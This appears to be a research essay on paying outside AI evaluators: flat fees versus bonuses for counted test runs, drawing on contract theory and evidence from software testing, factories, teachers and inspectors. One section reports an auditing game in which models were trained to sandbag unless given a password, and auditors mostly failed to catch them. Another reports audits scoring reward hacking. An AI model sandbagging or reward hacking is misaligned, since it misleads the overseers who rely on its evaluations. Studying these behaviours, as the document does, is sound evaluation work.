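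The proof also requires that the builder's cost depend only on total effort. If the cost also depends on how the builder divides that effort between tasks, the best bonus may be above zero.

Finally, flat pay works only if the builder is willing to do a worthwhile amount of work without a bonus, which is the easiest assumption to overlook.

### If nobody works without a bonus

If the evaluator in the running example had no baseline motivation, it would do nothing on flat pay, and the joint gain would be zero. A bonus rate of 1 would produce one unit of runs, worth 2 to the payer. Subtracting the evaluator's work cost of ½ and the risk premium of ½ leaves a joint gain of 1, all from counted runs.

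The formula for the best rate does not apply here because it assumes the evaluator does some of both tasks. It would give −0.57, but a bonus of 1 is clearly better than a payment that produces no work.

However, flat pay can beat the best bonus even when the evaluator has little baseline motivation. If we raise both baseline terms from zero together, flat pay overtakes the best bonus when they reach about 0.3, a tenth of their value in the running example. At that level, the evaluator on flat pay does only a fifth of a unit of each task, but probing is worth so much more than runs that even this small amount of it matters. If probing were worth less, the evaluator would need more baseline motivation for flat pay to be the better choice.

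Baseline motivation could also depend on the bonus. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, show how an incentive from a better-informed manager can worsen a worker's view of the task. A tester might take a bonus for runs as a sign that the payer considers evaluation dull, routine work. If a bonus rate of 1.5 lowered both baseline terms from 3 to 2, the benefit of the evaluation would be 8.7, compared with 14 if motivation were unaffected and 16 with flat pay. The theory does not require bonuses to have this effect, and whether they do in practice is an empirical question.

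### What keeps evaluators working on flat pay

Some people test AI models because they want to find dangers. OpenAI says that some of its outside assessors decline payment, which suggests that they have reasons to do the work besides the fee, but doesn't show how hard they search.

Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak modeled workers with this kind of motivation in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). In their model, a project either succeeds or fails, and the worker's effort determines the chance of success. Success is worth something to the employer and may also give the worker personal satisfaction. If the worker's other job options are poor, the best bonus is half the difference between the employer's value for success and the worker's. For example, if the employer values success at 0.4 and the worker values it at 0.2, the bonus should be 0.1. If the worker values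 success as much as the employer does, the bonus should be zero, and the worker will still try harder than the less motivated worker did with a bonus.

This result supports flat pay for committed evaluators even without the multitask problem. But in the model, the worker's satisfaction depends on whose project it is. Besley and Ghatak find that workers who share their employer's mission work harder for a smaller bonus. A tester may be keener to probe for a public safety institute than for a developer that hopes to release its AI model next week. If so, flat pay will be safer for the institute than for the developer.

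In Besley and Ghatak's model, workers with better alternatives elsewhere also need a larger bonus. This result doesn't carry over to an evaluator whose staff could earn much more at an AI developer, because the model's employer can pay for the outcome it wants, while an evaluator's payer can count only part of the work. A larger fixed sum would help to keep the staff without encouraging more runs.

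Evaluators may also work hard because they want to be hired again. *Career Concerns, Monetary Incentives and Job Design* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2004) gives the example of a doctor who can treat more patients or spend more time with each. The hospital can pay by the number of patients but can't write the quality of treatment into a contract. But other hospitals learn about that quality through professional networks, so good care improves the doctor's prospects. Similarly, other testers might recognise an evaluator's clever probe in a published report.

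Kaarbøe and Olsen's cost function has the same form as the running example's, without baseline motivation, and their worker doesn't mind risk. Suppose runs and probing are worth 2 each and the cross term is ½. If the reputational reward for a unit of probing is less than about 0.85, the payer should give up on probing and reward runs at their full value of 2. Above that level, the payer should encourage both, and the total reward for a unit of runs (the bonus plus any boost to the evaluator's reputation) should be 1 plus half the reputational reward for probing. If the reputational reward for probing is 1, for example, the total reward for runs should be 1.5.

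A good reputation for probing can therefore justify a larger bonus for runs, because that reputation keeps the evaluator from neglecting probing. But if reputation already rewards runs by 1.5, the payer should add no bonus for them.

### When reputation rewards the count

Reputation does not necessarily favour the work that is hardest to count. Holmström notes that career incentives can be unbalanced because some signs of performance are more visible than others. An evaluator can put "10,000 test runs" on its website, but outsiders will find it harder to judge whether it was right to drop a lead. System cards sometimes don't name the evaluators, so a developer may benefit from a good probe while the tester gets no public credit.

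Holmström also observes that performance indicators can have surprisingly strong effects, alone or with modest bonuses, because they signal what managers want. A payer offering a fixed fee could still get too many runs if it asked for the total in every progress report. Firms sometimes weaken such pressures by basing raises and promotions on seniority. A funder might do the same with a multi-year grant whose renewal doesn't depend on the number of tests.

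In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) find that government officials have weaker career incentives when their agency pursues several missions, especially if outsiders are unsure what those missions are. An evaluator that tests models, advises governments and publishes research could have the same problem, since an unimpressive test report might only mean that it was busy with other work. They also find that professionalization gives an agency a sense of mission. The AI Office's workshop on evaluators' qualifications suggests that AI evaluation is at an early stage of professionalization.

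### Whom flat pay attracts

Contract terms also affect who applies. In *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*, Ghatak (2026) describes how organisations with a social mission can attract committed workers at lower wages, while commercial employers attract others by paying more. He cites evidence that people accept pay cuts to work in mission-driven organisations and are more satisfied with their jobs. By the same reasoning, flat pay should appeal to testers who enjoy probing and put off those who hope to earn a lot from repetitive runs.

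Flat pay should also appeal to people who hope to do very little work. A payer that can't observe how much evaluators probe will struggle to tell these people from the enthusiasts, at least on the first contract.

An experiment in Rwandan primary schools gives some support to this worry. Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2020), in *Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants*, randomly assigned local teacher labour markets to advertise either a fixed wage or performance pay. After hiring, they unexpectedly re-randomised the contracts by school. Some teachers who had applied for a fixed wage therefore received performance pay, and vice versa, so the researchers could separate the effect of who applied from the effect of how hard they worked.

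By the second year, performance pay had raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations through greater effort by teachers. The total effect, including differences in who applied, was 0.20. Performance pay does not seem to have attracted worse teachers, at least judging by their pupils' learning.

I would give this result limited weight for AI evaluators. Leaver and colleagues' contract paid teachers for their pupils' performance, which is close to what a school wants. A bonus for test runs is more like paying teachers per lesson, and might attract quite different people.

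### The case for a bonus anyway

Kaarbøe and Olsen examine a result by Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole in which an agency should receive a fixed sum and no bonuses. The result holds if tasks are perfect substitutes, a contract can cover only one of them, the payer cares only about total effort, and career incentives are equal across the other tasks. Kaarbøe and Olsen consider these assumptions strong and argue that payers can typically offer some bonus without workers abandoning the other tasks.

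A bonus need not end probing, but it can displace enough probing to leave the payer worse off, as the bonus rate of 1.5 does in the running example.

Holmström and Milgrom's comparison of employees with independent contractors offers a different argument for bonuses. Contractors own the assets they work with and benefit when those assets become more valuable. On flat pay, they would concentrate on improving their assets and neglect the client's immediate needs, so the client has to pay them for current output. Holmström and Milgrom suggest that this may be why newspapers pay freelance writers by the word and staff reporters a fixed wage.

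An outside evaluator often owns its test suites, software and reputation. If a startling discovery would make it famous, it may prefer to look for one rather than repeat the dull tests a developer needs to compare a new model with its previous one. A bonus for runs could then offset that preference. This argument is good when evaluators can publish their findings and get credit for them, but weaker when the discovery stays confidential or when large test counts are what impress future clients.

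Flat pay also doesn't ensure that the evaluator will do the routine runs. But a developer that needs 1,000 runs can require them in the contract without paying extra for any runs beyond that.

### What a payer could check

A payer considering a bonus could start by asking what the evaluator would stop doing to complete another 500 runs. If the evaluator would give up half a day of probing, and the payer would rather have the probing than the runs, flat pay is better.

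Timesheets and query logs can help show whether required runs crowd out probing. A payer with several contracts could require more runs in some of them and see whether the hours spent on probing fall. Hours don't measure the quality of the probing, but if they hold steady or rise, the runs are probably not crowding it out. The payer should make this comparison before offering any bonus, because a bonus would give evaluators a reason to distort their records.

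An evaluator's past work for a fixed fee is the best guide to its baseline motivation. The payer can look for leads the evaluator followed without being asked, and ask the evaluator's testers which ideas they tried and abandoned. If the testers can describe only the agreed tests, a larger fixed fee is unlikely to produce much probing beyond those tests.

The payer should also check that its pay is really flat, with no grant renewal that depends on the number of tests. If the evaluator has to buy model access out of a fixed fee, each query costs it money, including the queries it needs for probing. The payer can remove that charge by covering queries separately, as OpenAI's credits can do, but credits worth more than the queries cost would again act as a bonus.

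Some contracts cover only a fixed test suite. Software runs the suite with its own query allowance, and a different team does the probing. Paying by the run is reasonable in these cases because there is little or no probing for the bonus to displace.

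## Does exploratory probing find dangers that counted tests miss?

In the running example, flat pay beats a bonus only if a unit of exploratory probing is worth more than twice as much as a unit of counted runs. This condition is hard to check with AI models because nobody has a full list of a model's dangers to compare with an evaluator's findings. With ordinary software, researchers can plant faults in a program and see how many each kind of testing finds.

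### Testing a text editor

A scripted tester writes test cases in advance, with inputs and expected results, then runs them. An exploratory tester designs each test on the spot. Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, report two experiments comparing these approaches, one they ran with Casper Lassenius in 2007 and a later replication. In both, master's students tested jEdit, an open-source text editor, with both planted and genuine faults. Each student used both approaches, on different features. Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014), in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, used the same editor but included professional testers and assigned each person to one approach.

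| Experiment | Testers | Time | Faults per tester, exploring | Faults per tester, scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 original | 79 students | 90 minutes for each approach, plus about 7 hours to write scripts | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Replication by Itkonen and Mäntylä | 51 students | No limit; on average 4.6 hours exploring, 14.1 writing scripts and 5.4 running them | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Afzal and colleagues | 46 students, 24 professionals | 90 minutes, including writing scripts | 8.3 | 1.8 |

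In the first two experiments, the differences in faults found were small enough to be due to chance, but scripted testing took far longer. When Afzal and colleagues made testers write and run their scripts within the same 90 minutes, the explorers found more than four times as many faults. About 45% of the faults they found were severe or critical, compared with 26% for the scripted testers. The explorers also found 30 faults that appeared only when a tester combined three or more inputs or actions, while the scripted testers found 2.

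The value of an hour of exploring therefore depends on whether someone has already written the scripts. In the replication, students found 1.49 faults per hour of exploring and 0.33 per hour of scripted testing, including the time spent writing scripts, a ratio of 4.5. Without the writing time, the scripted figure rises to 1.32 and the ratio falls to 1.1, well below the ratio of 2 that would justify flat pay in the running example. An AI evaluator that has to build new tests for each model is closer to the first case, while one that has a good test suite is closer to the second, and software can run most of its tests.

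The replication also provides direct but limited evidence that exploring finds few faults that scripts miss. Together, the 51 students found 46 different faults: 38 with both approaches, 2 only by exploring and 6 only with scripts. But each student had written their own scripts, so the scripted tests drew on 51 people's ideas, whereas an evaluator that runs one test suite repeatedly draws only on the ideas of whoever wrote it.

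Students who spent longer exploring did not find noticeably more faults. The correlation between hours and faults was 0.03 for exploring, compared with 0.45 for running scripts. A sample of 51 students could easily miss a modest relationship, and weaker testers may have needed more time. Still, if these students had been paid by the hour to explore, the slowest would have earned the most without finding more faults.

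Exploratory testing didn't produce more false alarms either. In the 2007 experiment, scripted testing led to twice as many false reports as exploratory testing, and in the replication the averages were 2.9 per student with scripts and 1.8 without. Afzal and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance.

Itkonen and Mäntylä suspect that time pressure harms scripted testing more than exploratory testing, which would matter to evaluators who have only days with a model. They describe a company that gave 14 testers, mostly ordinary users with two days' training, two days to explore a web publishing system just before its launch. The testers reported about 150 faults, and fixing the 65 most critical took three months. Nobody ran a scripted test for comparison, but the testers probably could not have written a thorough set of scripts in two days.

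### Does coverage predict what tests will find?

A payer worried about narrow testing could count coverage instead of runs. In software, coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests execute. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, built 31,000 test suites by drawing at random from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs. They used a tool to make thousands of copies of each program, each copy with one small error, and recorded how many errors each suite caught.

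Test suites with more tests caught more errors. Suites with higher coverage did too, but largely because they contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and errors caught was only low to moderate. For one program, a library for handling dates and times, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero when suite size was held constant. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested code but is a bad target.

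Other researchers at the same conference got a more favourable result. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) compares test suites across many open-source projects and reports that the simplest kind of coverage, the share of statements executed, best predicted how many planted errors a suite caught.

One author from each paper later joined a team that tried to settle the question. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that comparing random suites of a fixed size is misleading. If almost every suite of a given size catches a certain fault, suites with high and low coverage will do equally well, and the correlation between coverage and fault detection will be close to zero however useful coverage is. This objection is strongest for studies that look at one fault at a time,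 and weaker for Inozemtseva and Holmes, who scored each suite on thousands. But Chen and colleagues also ran a more realistic comparison with 231 real faults, in which tests chosen one by one to add coverage caught more faults than the same number of tests chosen at random.

Coverage is therefore a reasonable guide to which test to add next, but a suite with high coverage may still be weak. Similarly, an AI evaluator can try every category on a list of attacks without testing any of them well.

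The number of tests is even easier to misread. Chen and colleagues point out that a programmer can merge many tests into one, or split one into many, without changing what gets checked. In the 2014 experiment, the count predicted how many errors the tests caught, but developers presumably wrote those tests to check their programs. If they had been paid per test, the count might have been a much weaker predictor.

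### Searching AI models for a planted flaw

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five AI models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed at full ability on the tests, but the red team gave them odd behaviors, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. A blue team of three or four people then had to work out which models were sandbagging.

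The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers.

The blue team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance, and the team caught the sandbagger it had missed. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, and the final score was still only two out of five.

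This result suggests that skilled people can miss a hidden danger even when they have time to look around. It is also another case where hours worked were a poor guide to results, since the longer phase produced the worse score. A new kind of access helped most, combined with a simple measurement of the model's accuracy before and after training.

The exercise can't show how often auditors would catch a sandbagging model in practice, because it involved only one blue team and the red team had built the models to fool it. In an easier practice round, transcripts and prompting mostly worked, though the team still missed a sandbagging model. The false alarms probably have a more general cause, which is that auditors have no guide to how an honest AI model should sound. Someone who suspects a fault in jEdit, by contrast, can check the user's guide to see what the editor should do.

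In real evaluations, reading transcripts has revealed problems that the scores did not show. METR corrected its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 after reading transcripts. More runs with the same scoring would only have made METR more confident in the wrong number. The UK AI Security Institute's red-teamers found their attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards through open-ended work. These cases show that probing can find important problems, but not how often it does, because evaluators have less reason to publish searches that found nothing.

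### Twenty audits, many answers

Some automated tools now do a version of exploratory probing. Petri, one of the best known, has one AI model audit another. The auditor invents a scenario, plays the user and the surrounding software, and adapts to each reply. One or more other models then grade the transcript. An evaluator can run such audits in bulk, so they are easy to count.

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, showed that that count can reveal little. They ran about 20 audits in each condition and varied the auditor's background material. In some conditions the auditor could use a sample of real software, and in others it could use transcripts of the tested model's earlier performance on a related benchmark. The next table gives the average scores for reward hacking in coding tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10.

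| Auditor and tested model | No extra material | Sample software | Earlier transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing itself | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5 looks either almost free of reward hacking or highly prone to it, depending on what its auditor could read. Even with no extra material, it scored 1.7 with one auditor and 4.8 with the other. A report that gave only the count, "20 audits", would omit these differences.

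The transcripts may not have mattered much. Slater and colleagues got most of the same increase by giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract. The increase disappeared when they described reward hacking in different terms. The extra material also had no consistent effect in tests of whether models would follow harmful instructions or give in to a user who pressed for a bad change to the code.

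It isn't clear which score is closest to the truth. The sample software may have limited the scenarios the auditor came up with, or it may have made the scenario realistic enough for the tested model to behave better. Running each audit 2,000 times instead of 20 would give more precise averages but wouldn't show which explanation is right. That requires trying different set-ups and working out why their scores differ, which the number of audits doesn't measure. Slater and colleagues recommend careful piloting, including with several auditor models.

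### What many runs can show

The same experiment is also a good argument for counted runs. With only one audit in each condition, Slater and colleagues couldn't have distinguished the effect of the background material from ordinary variation between audits.

Testing an AI model takes more repetition than testing a text editor. A fault in jEdit usually reappears whenever someone repeats the same steps, but an AI model may respond differently to the same prompt each time. One transcript of a failure shows that it can happen, but not whether it happens once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand. If a model succeeds at a task half the time, 20 runs will usually estimate its success rate to within about 22 percentage points, and 2,000 runs to within about 2. To find out whether a new model is slightly more dangerous than the last one, a developer needs the larger number of runs and needs to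 test both models on the same tasks.

Rare failures also call for many runs. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in 1,000 runs, an evaluator has a 10% chance of seeing it in 100 runs and a 95% chance in 3,000. Even a skilled tester would struggle to do 3,000 runs by hand, yet a model that performs the task a million times a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. When an evaluator already knows where to look and only needs the failure to occur, running many automated tests will work better than skilled manual testing.

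Scripts are also easier to check, because another evaluator can run the same script and see whether the result is the same. Students who explored jEdit had trouble keeping a log of what they had done. Itkonen and Mäntylä accept that written test cases make testing easier to manage in large organisations. A government deciding whether to restrict a model would have good reason to want evidence that someone else can reproduce.

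### The value of the next hour

A payer has to decide whether to buy more runs or more probing next, given the work the evaluator has already done, rather than which is more valuable overall. If an evaluator has completed 1,000 runs of a test suite, how much another 500 would add depends on how often the suite triggers the failure in question.

| How often the failure occurs | Chance of seeing it in the first 1,000 runs | Chance that the next 500 reveal it for the first time |
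|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 100 | Over 99.9% | Almost 0 |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 63% | 14% |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 10% | 4% |
| 1 run in 100,000 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

The extra runs are most useful in the middle of the table. They add almost nothing if the failure is common, because the evaluator has almost certainly seen it already. They add nothing if the suite doesn't include the situation that causes the failure, and this is where probing has its advantage. If half a day of probing has a 5% chance of uncovering an equally serious danger, it is a better choice than another 500 runs in every row except the second.

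Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in real software. Some faults made so many of the available tests fail that a small random sample would almost certainly catch them. But 30% of the faults could each be caught by only one available test, so the chance of catching them rose in proportion to the number of tests sampled. Running more tests helped catch these faults only because someone had already written the right one.

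Probing has diminishing returns too. Testers usually try their most promising ideas first and may later return to old ones. A review that Itkonen and Mäntylä cite found that combining different testers reveals more faults than combining different techniques. If that holds for AI, a payer may learn more from one day with a new tester than from a tenth day with the same one.

The running example leaves all this out by giving each kind of work a fixed value per unit. Those values might be about right for an evaluator that has already run the standard tests, but if it hasn't run any, the first few hundred test runs could easily be worth more than a day of probing.

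### Which risks need which kind of testing

Scripted runs are best for tracking abilities that evaluators already know how to test. In a simulated cyberattack, for example, evaluators can check whether the model got into the target system and repeat the same task with each new version of the model. Probing still matters if the model might succeed in a way the task's designers hadn't considered, or score well by cheating.

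Running many automated tests is a good way to find rare misbehaviour in AI agents that many people use, such as occasionally deleting files without permission. This may happen far too rarely for a person testing by hand to notice. People still have to choose realistic scenarios and read some of the transcripts.

Safeguards against misuse need more exploratory probing, because attackers will also adapt to what they see. A model that resists 10,000 known attacks may still fail against a new one, and an attacker needs only one that works. Once a tester has found a weakness, repeated runs can show how reliably it can be exploited and whether the developer's fix has worked.

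Biological risks are harder to test with a script, because evaluators can't safely let a model help someone make a real weapon to see whether it works. Question sets are useful for comparing models, but an expert may notice that an answer solves a problem the question's author never considered. An expert may also notice a danger that no test covers because nobody has described it yet.

More runs or more reading may not be enough to detect sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on examples of the test task to remove any sandbagging. An outside evaluator can do this only if the developer lets it train the model.

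## What happened when other workers were paid or judged on counts?

Exploratory probing can find dangers that scripted tests miss, but that matters for pay only if a bonus for counted work would reduce such probing. Economists have tested whether these bonuses reduce uncounted work by rewarding factory workers, teachers and doctors for one part of their job and recording what happened to the rest. Environmental inspectors and financial auditors are more like AI evaluators, because they also look for problems that someone may want to hide.

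### Clocks and alarms in Fujian

A good test of the theory has to measure work that the employer can't see. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) studied 126 workers in five electronics and clock factories in Fujian, China. The workers did simple jobs, such as packing alarms and fitting parts into clock modules. The factories recorded how many units each worker finished, but inspected at most 5% of the units for quality and kept no record of who had made each one. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every unit.

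Each session lasted about three days. After a baseline period, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and the other half received one that only encouraged them to work hard. The two groups then swapped. The target was on average 24% above baseline output, and the bonus came to about 40% of base pay.

Hourly output was 9.4% above the baseline with an encouraging letter alone and 25.6% above it with the bonus. The average defect rate was 0.9% in the baseline period, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. After allowing for differences between workers, Hong and colleagues estimate that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72% compared with the letter. The exact percentage is uncertain because it comes from a calculation with logarithms, which cannot handle zeros, and workers made no defects in about a quarter of the recorded hours. The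 researchers found the same pattern using the plain defect rate, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The encouraging letter raised output without measurably increasing defects, once the researchers adjusted for differences between workers, so these workers could speed up to a point without becoming careless. But the bonus made them work faster than the letter did, and some of the extra defects may have come from the speed itself.

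The bonus had very different effects in different factories. Workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage produced 29.0% more with the bonus than with the letter, and their defect rate nearly doubled. Workers who already earned a piece rate (a payment for each unit) produced only 3.7% more, and the change in their defects could have been due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already close to their limit.

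This doesn't show that piece rates are harmless. People who had long been paid by the unit may have been cutting corners before the researchers arrived, and the tasks differed too much between factories for defect rates to show whether they were. Adding a bonus to an evaluator's fixed fee would repeat what the researchers did with the flat-wage workers.

The factories may still have gained from the bonus. If we treat each unit as one chance for a defect, output went from 100 units with 1.2 defects to about 116 units with 1.9. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, a factory would gain unless one defect cost it as much as 25 good units, or about 13 if the 72% estimate is right. A badly packed alarm is unlikely to cost that much. But a missed danger in an AI model could easily matter more than 25 routine test runs, so the same trade-off could be a bad one in AI evaluation.

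### Prizes for Kenyan teachers

Holmström and Milgrom's leading example was paying teachers by test scores. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer studied such a programme in western Kenya in *Teacher Incentives* (2010). In 1998 and 1999, the Dutch charity International Child Support offered prizes to teachers of grades 4 to 8 in 50 primary schools, chosen at random from 100. Teachers could win a suit, a tea set or bed linen, worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary, if their school's pupils did well in the district exams or improved enough. Pupils who missed the exam counted as very low scores, so teachers had no reason to keep weak pupils away.

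By the second year, the prize schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the formula that determined the prizes. About two-thirds of this gain came from getting more pupils to take the exam, which didn't in itself improve their education. Exam participation rose by 7 percentage points, but the dropout rate didn't change, so the extra exam takers would have been enrolled anyway.

Pupils who sat the exam also scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Glewwe and colleagues found almost no gain on a separate test that had no prizes attached and mostly fill-in-the-blank questions. Their estimates are too imprecise to show that the results on the two tests differed. But pupils in prize schools improved more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank ones, which suggests that they learned to guess instead of leaving blanks. The gain on the prize formula disappeared in the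 year after the programme ended.

The prizes changed only one thing teachers did: according to headmasters, they held more exam-preparation sessions, with a difference of about 7 percentage points in the second year. Teachers had been absent about a fifth of the time, and the prizes didn't reduce their absences. Teachers also didn't set more homework or change how they taught.

The prizes therefore led teachers to do more narrow exam preparation, but there is no sign that this crowded out anything else. Attendance, homework and scores on the unrewarded test neither improved nor fell. One likely reason they didn't fall is that teachers held the preparation sessions outside ordinary lessons, in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays. The theory's cross term would then be close to zero. Similarly, a bonus for automated runs might produce many runs of little value without reducing probing,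 if the runs use none of the testers' time or queries.

Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the programme, but pupils' reports showed no difference in homework between prize schools and the others. If a payer asks its evaluators whether a bonus has changed their probing, their answers may be similarly unreliable.

Another programme for teachers, a trial in India by Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman, had different results. Glewwe and colleagues report that pupils also improved on unfamiliar questions designed to test understanding and in subjects that earned no bonus. Some of those questions were multiple choice, so better guessing may explain part of the gain. Glewwe and colleagues also suggest that modest rewards for a whole school may encourage easy ways to raise scores, while strong rewards for individual teachers may motivate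 them to improve pupils' learning. If so, a small bonus may not be safer than a large one.

### Twice as many inspections in India

Inspection resembles AI evaluation more than factory work or teaching does, because an inspector has to decide where to look. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate for one group of industrial plants. The extra inspections had to be assigned at random. The experiment tested a quota instead of a bonus, but both direct effort towards something an outsider can count.

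The experiment raised the counts of inspections and citations, but the plants with extra inspections became only slightly more compliant. In a 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues report that the regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect these plants, and to cite them for breaking pollution standards, as plants in the comparison group. But it was no more likely to identify the extreme polluters, whose emissions were five times the legal standard.

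The extra visits did so little because the regulator was already targeting the plants it expected to be dirtiest. When it could choose, it might visit one of these plants ten times, while it inspected half of all plants less than once a year. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment's results to simulate other ways of assigning inspections. They estimate that the visits the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have.

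By coincidence, probing is also worth three times as much as counted runs in the running example. If each compulsory visit displaced half a visit that the regulator would have chosen, the regulator would lose more than it gained. The experiment provides evidence about the value of judgement, but it doesn't show how many chosen visits a quota displaces, because its purpose was to add inspections.

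The study also gives a reason to keep some compulsory inspections. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so some serious polluters may have been plants it didn't suspect. Random visits can reveal these plants and show whether the regulator chooses its targets well, which it can't learn by visiting only the plants it already distrusts. In the same way, an AI evaluator could use a standard set of tests to check whether its testers' hunches about where to look are right.

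### Auditors and the safety of standard procedures

Financial auditors have even more in common with AI evaluators. They are trained professionals who check another organisation's claims, and their clean reports are just as hard to interpret. *Auditing Standards, Professional Judgment, and Audit Quality* (Gao and Zhang, 2019) models what happens when auditing rules become stricter.

Stricter standards make it harder for an auditor with poor motives to skimp. But they also leave less room for judgement, which encourages a "compliance mentality" and gives auditors less reason to become competent. Audit quality can therefore rise or fall, but Gao and Zhang find that stricter standards always increase audit fees.

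The running example leaves out this effect on competence because it assumes the evaluator is equally skilled whatever the bonus rate. In practice, testers who earn more for each run may see little point in spending months learning to probe well. A payer that tried a bonus for a few weeks would see how existing testers divided their time, but not the skills that they and later testers never learned.

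Gao and Zhang's argument is theoretical. *Does an Audit Judgment Rule Increase or Decrease Auditors' Use of Innovative Audit Procedures?* (Kang, Piercey and Trotman, 2019) reports an experiment suggesting that giving auditors more freedom may not be enough to make them use it. An audit judgment rule would protect auditors from being penalized for reasonable decisions made in good faith. Kang and colleagues found that this protection may push auditors further towards traditional procedures, even though the auditors believed the innovative ones to be more effective. In a supplementary experiment with experienced auditors, reassurance from their firm's national office that the innovative procedures were reasonable didn't solve this problem.

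The experiment was about legal protection, so it can't show how auditors respond to bonuses or tight time budgets. But it does suggest a weakness in flat pay, which removes the financial reward for routine runs without removing the fear of blame. An evaluator that fears blame for missing a danger may still prefer a well-known test suite to an unusual line of attack, because the suite is easier to defend afterwards.

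### Bonuses that did little harm

Some studies have looked for crowding out and found little. *Can you get what you pay for?* (Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal, 2010) examined two bonus schemes for groups of doctors in California. In 2002, PacifiCare, a large health insurer, announced bonuses for groups that reached targets on five measures of care, such as screening rates for cervical and breast cancer. An average group could earn up to about $30,000 a year. In 2003, PacifiCare and five other insurers began a joint scheme with potential bonuses about ten times as large.

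The researchers compared these groups with others that PacifiCare paid in the Pacific Northwest, where neither scheme applied. The smaller scheme had no clear effect on the cancer screening it rewarded. The next table gives results for the larger scheme, in percentage points relative to the Northwest.

| Measure of care | Did the larger scheme reward it? | Change in 2003 | Change in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
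| Cervical cancer screening | Yes | +3.5 | +6.0 |
| Breast cancer screening | Yes | No clear change | No clear change |
| Appropriate asthma medication | Yes | No clear change | No clear change |
| Chlamydia screening | From 2004 | −5.3 | No clear change |
| Use of preferred antibiotics | No, but PacifiCare paid a small bonus | −2.8 | −3.4 |
| Appropriate use of antibiotics | No | No clear change | −4.0 |

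Chlamydia screening comes closest to the pattern the theory predicts. Its rates fell behind those in the Northwest while the payment scheme left it out, and began to recover once the insurers added it. Mullen and colleagues had expected rates to rise from the start, because a computerized reminder system set up for cancer screening could also have covered chlamydia. They suggest this didn't happen because adding another test to the system would have cost something without bringing in any extra payment.

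The fall in the two antibiotic measures also fits the theory, because these measures depend more on doctors' time and judgement than on reminders. But the comparison is weak because it includes only 11 groups in the Northwest for one measure and five for the other. Other unrewarded measures, such as cholesterol drug management, didn't change noticeably. Mullen and colleagues conclude that the schemes neither greatly improved care nor notably disrupted it, though they say they could check only some of the possible side effects.

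Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, tried to explain why the evidence on multitasking is mixed. In their experiments, workers on a piece rate did better-quality work than workers on a flat wage, although the theory predicts the opposite. They suggest that workers don't know how well an employer can check quality. An employer that pays by the unit seems confident it will notice bad work, so workers take more care.

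In Bénabou and Tirole's theory, workers also draw conclusions from the pay they are offered, but a bonus can make the work seem unpleasant, whereas here it makes carelessness seem risky. Which conclusion a worker draws presumably depends on what they already know about the job and the employer.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference may depend on whether anyone could see the unrewarded work. Hong and colleagues chose tasks in which managers could not trace a defect to the person responsible. In one of the same factories, Tanjim Hossain and John List had earlier offered a bonus for output on tasks whose quality managers could observe, and found no loss of quality. The Californian doctors' work was also visible because PacifiCare published performance reports on its medical groups, so neglecting an unpaid measure could still damage a group's reputation.

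The doctors are a weaker counterexample than they first appear, because Mullen and colleagues could study only the kinds of care that somebody already measured. If doctors spent less time listening to patients, the reports would not have shown it.

The size of the reward also matters, but a generous reward doesn't always have a large effect. The Chinese bonus added about 40% to a day's pay. A Kenyan prize was worth roughly 2% to 4% of a year's salary, and teachers received it only if their school won. PacifiCare's first scheme was small and changed little. But the piece-rate workers in Fujian barely responded to a bonus the researchers had designed to be generous, presumably because they had little room to speed up.

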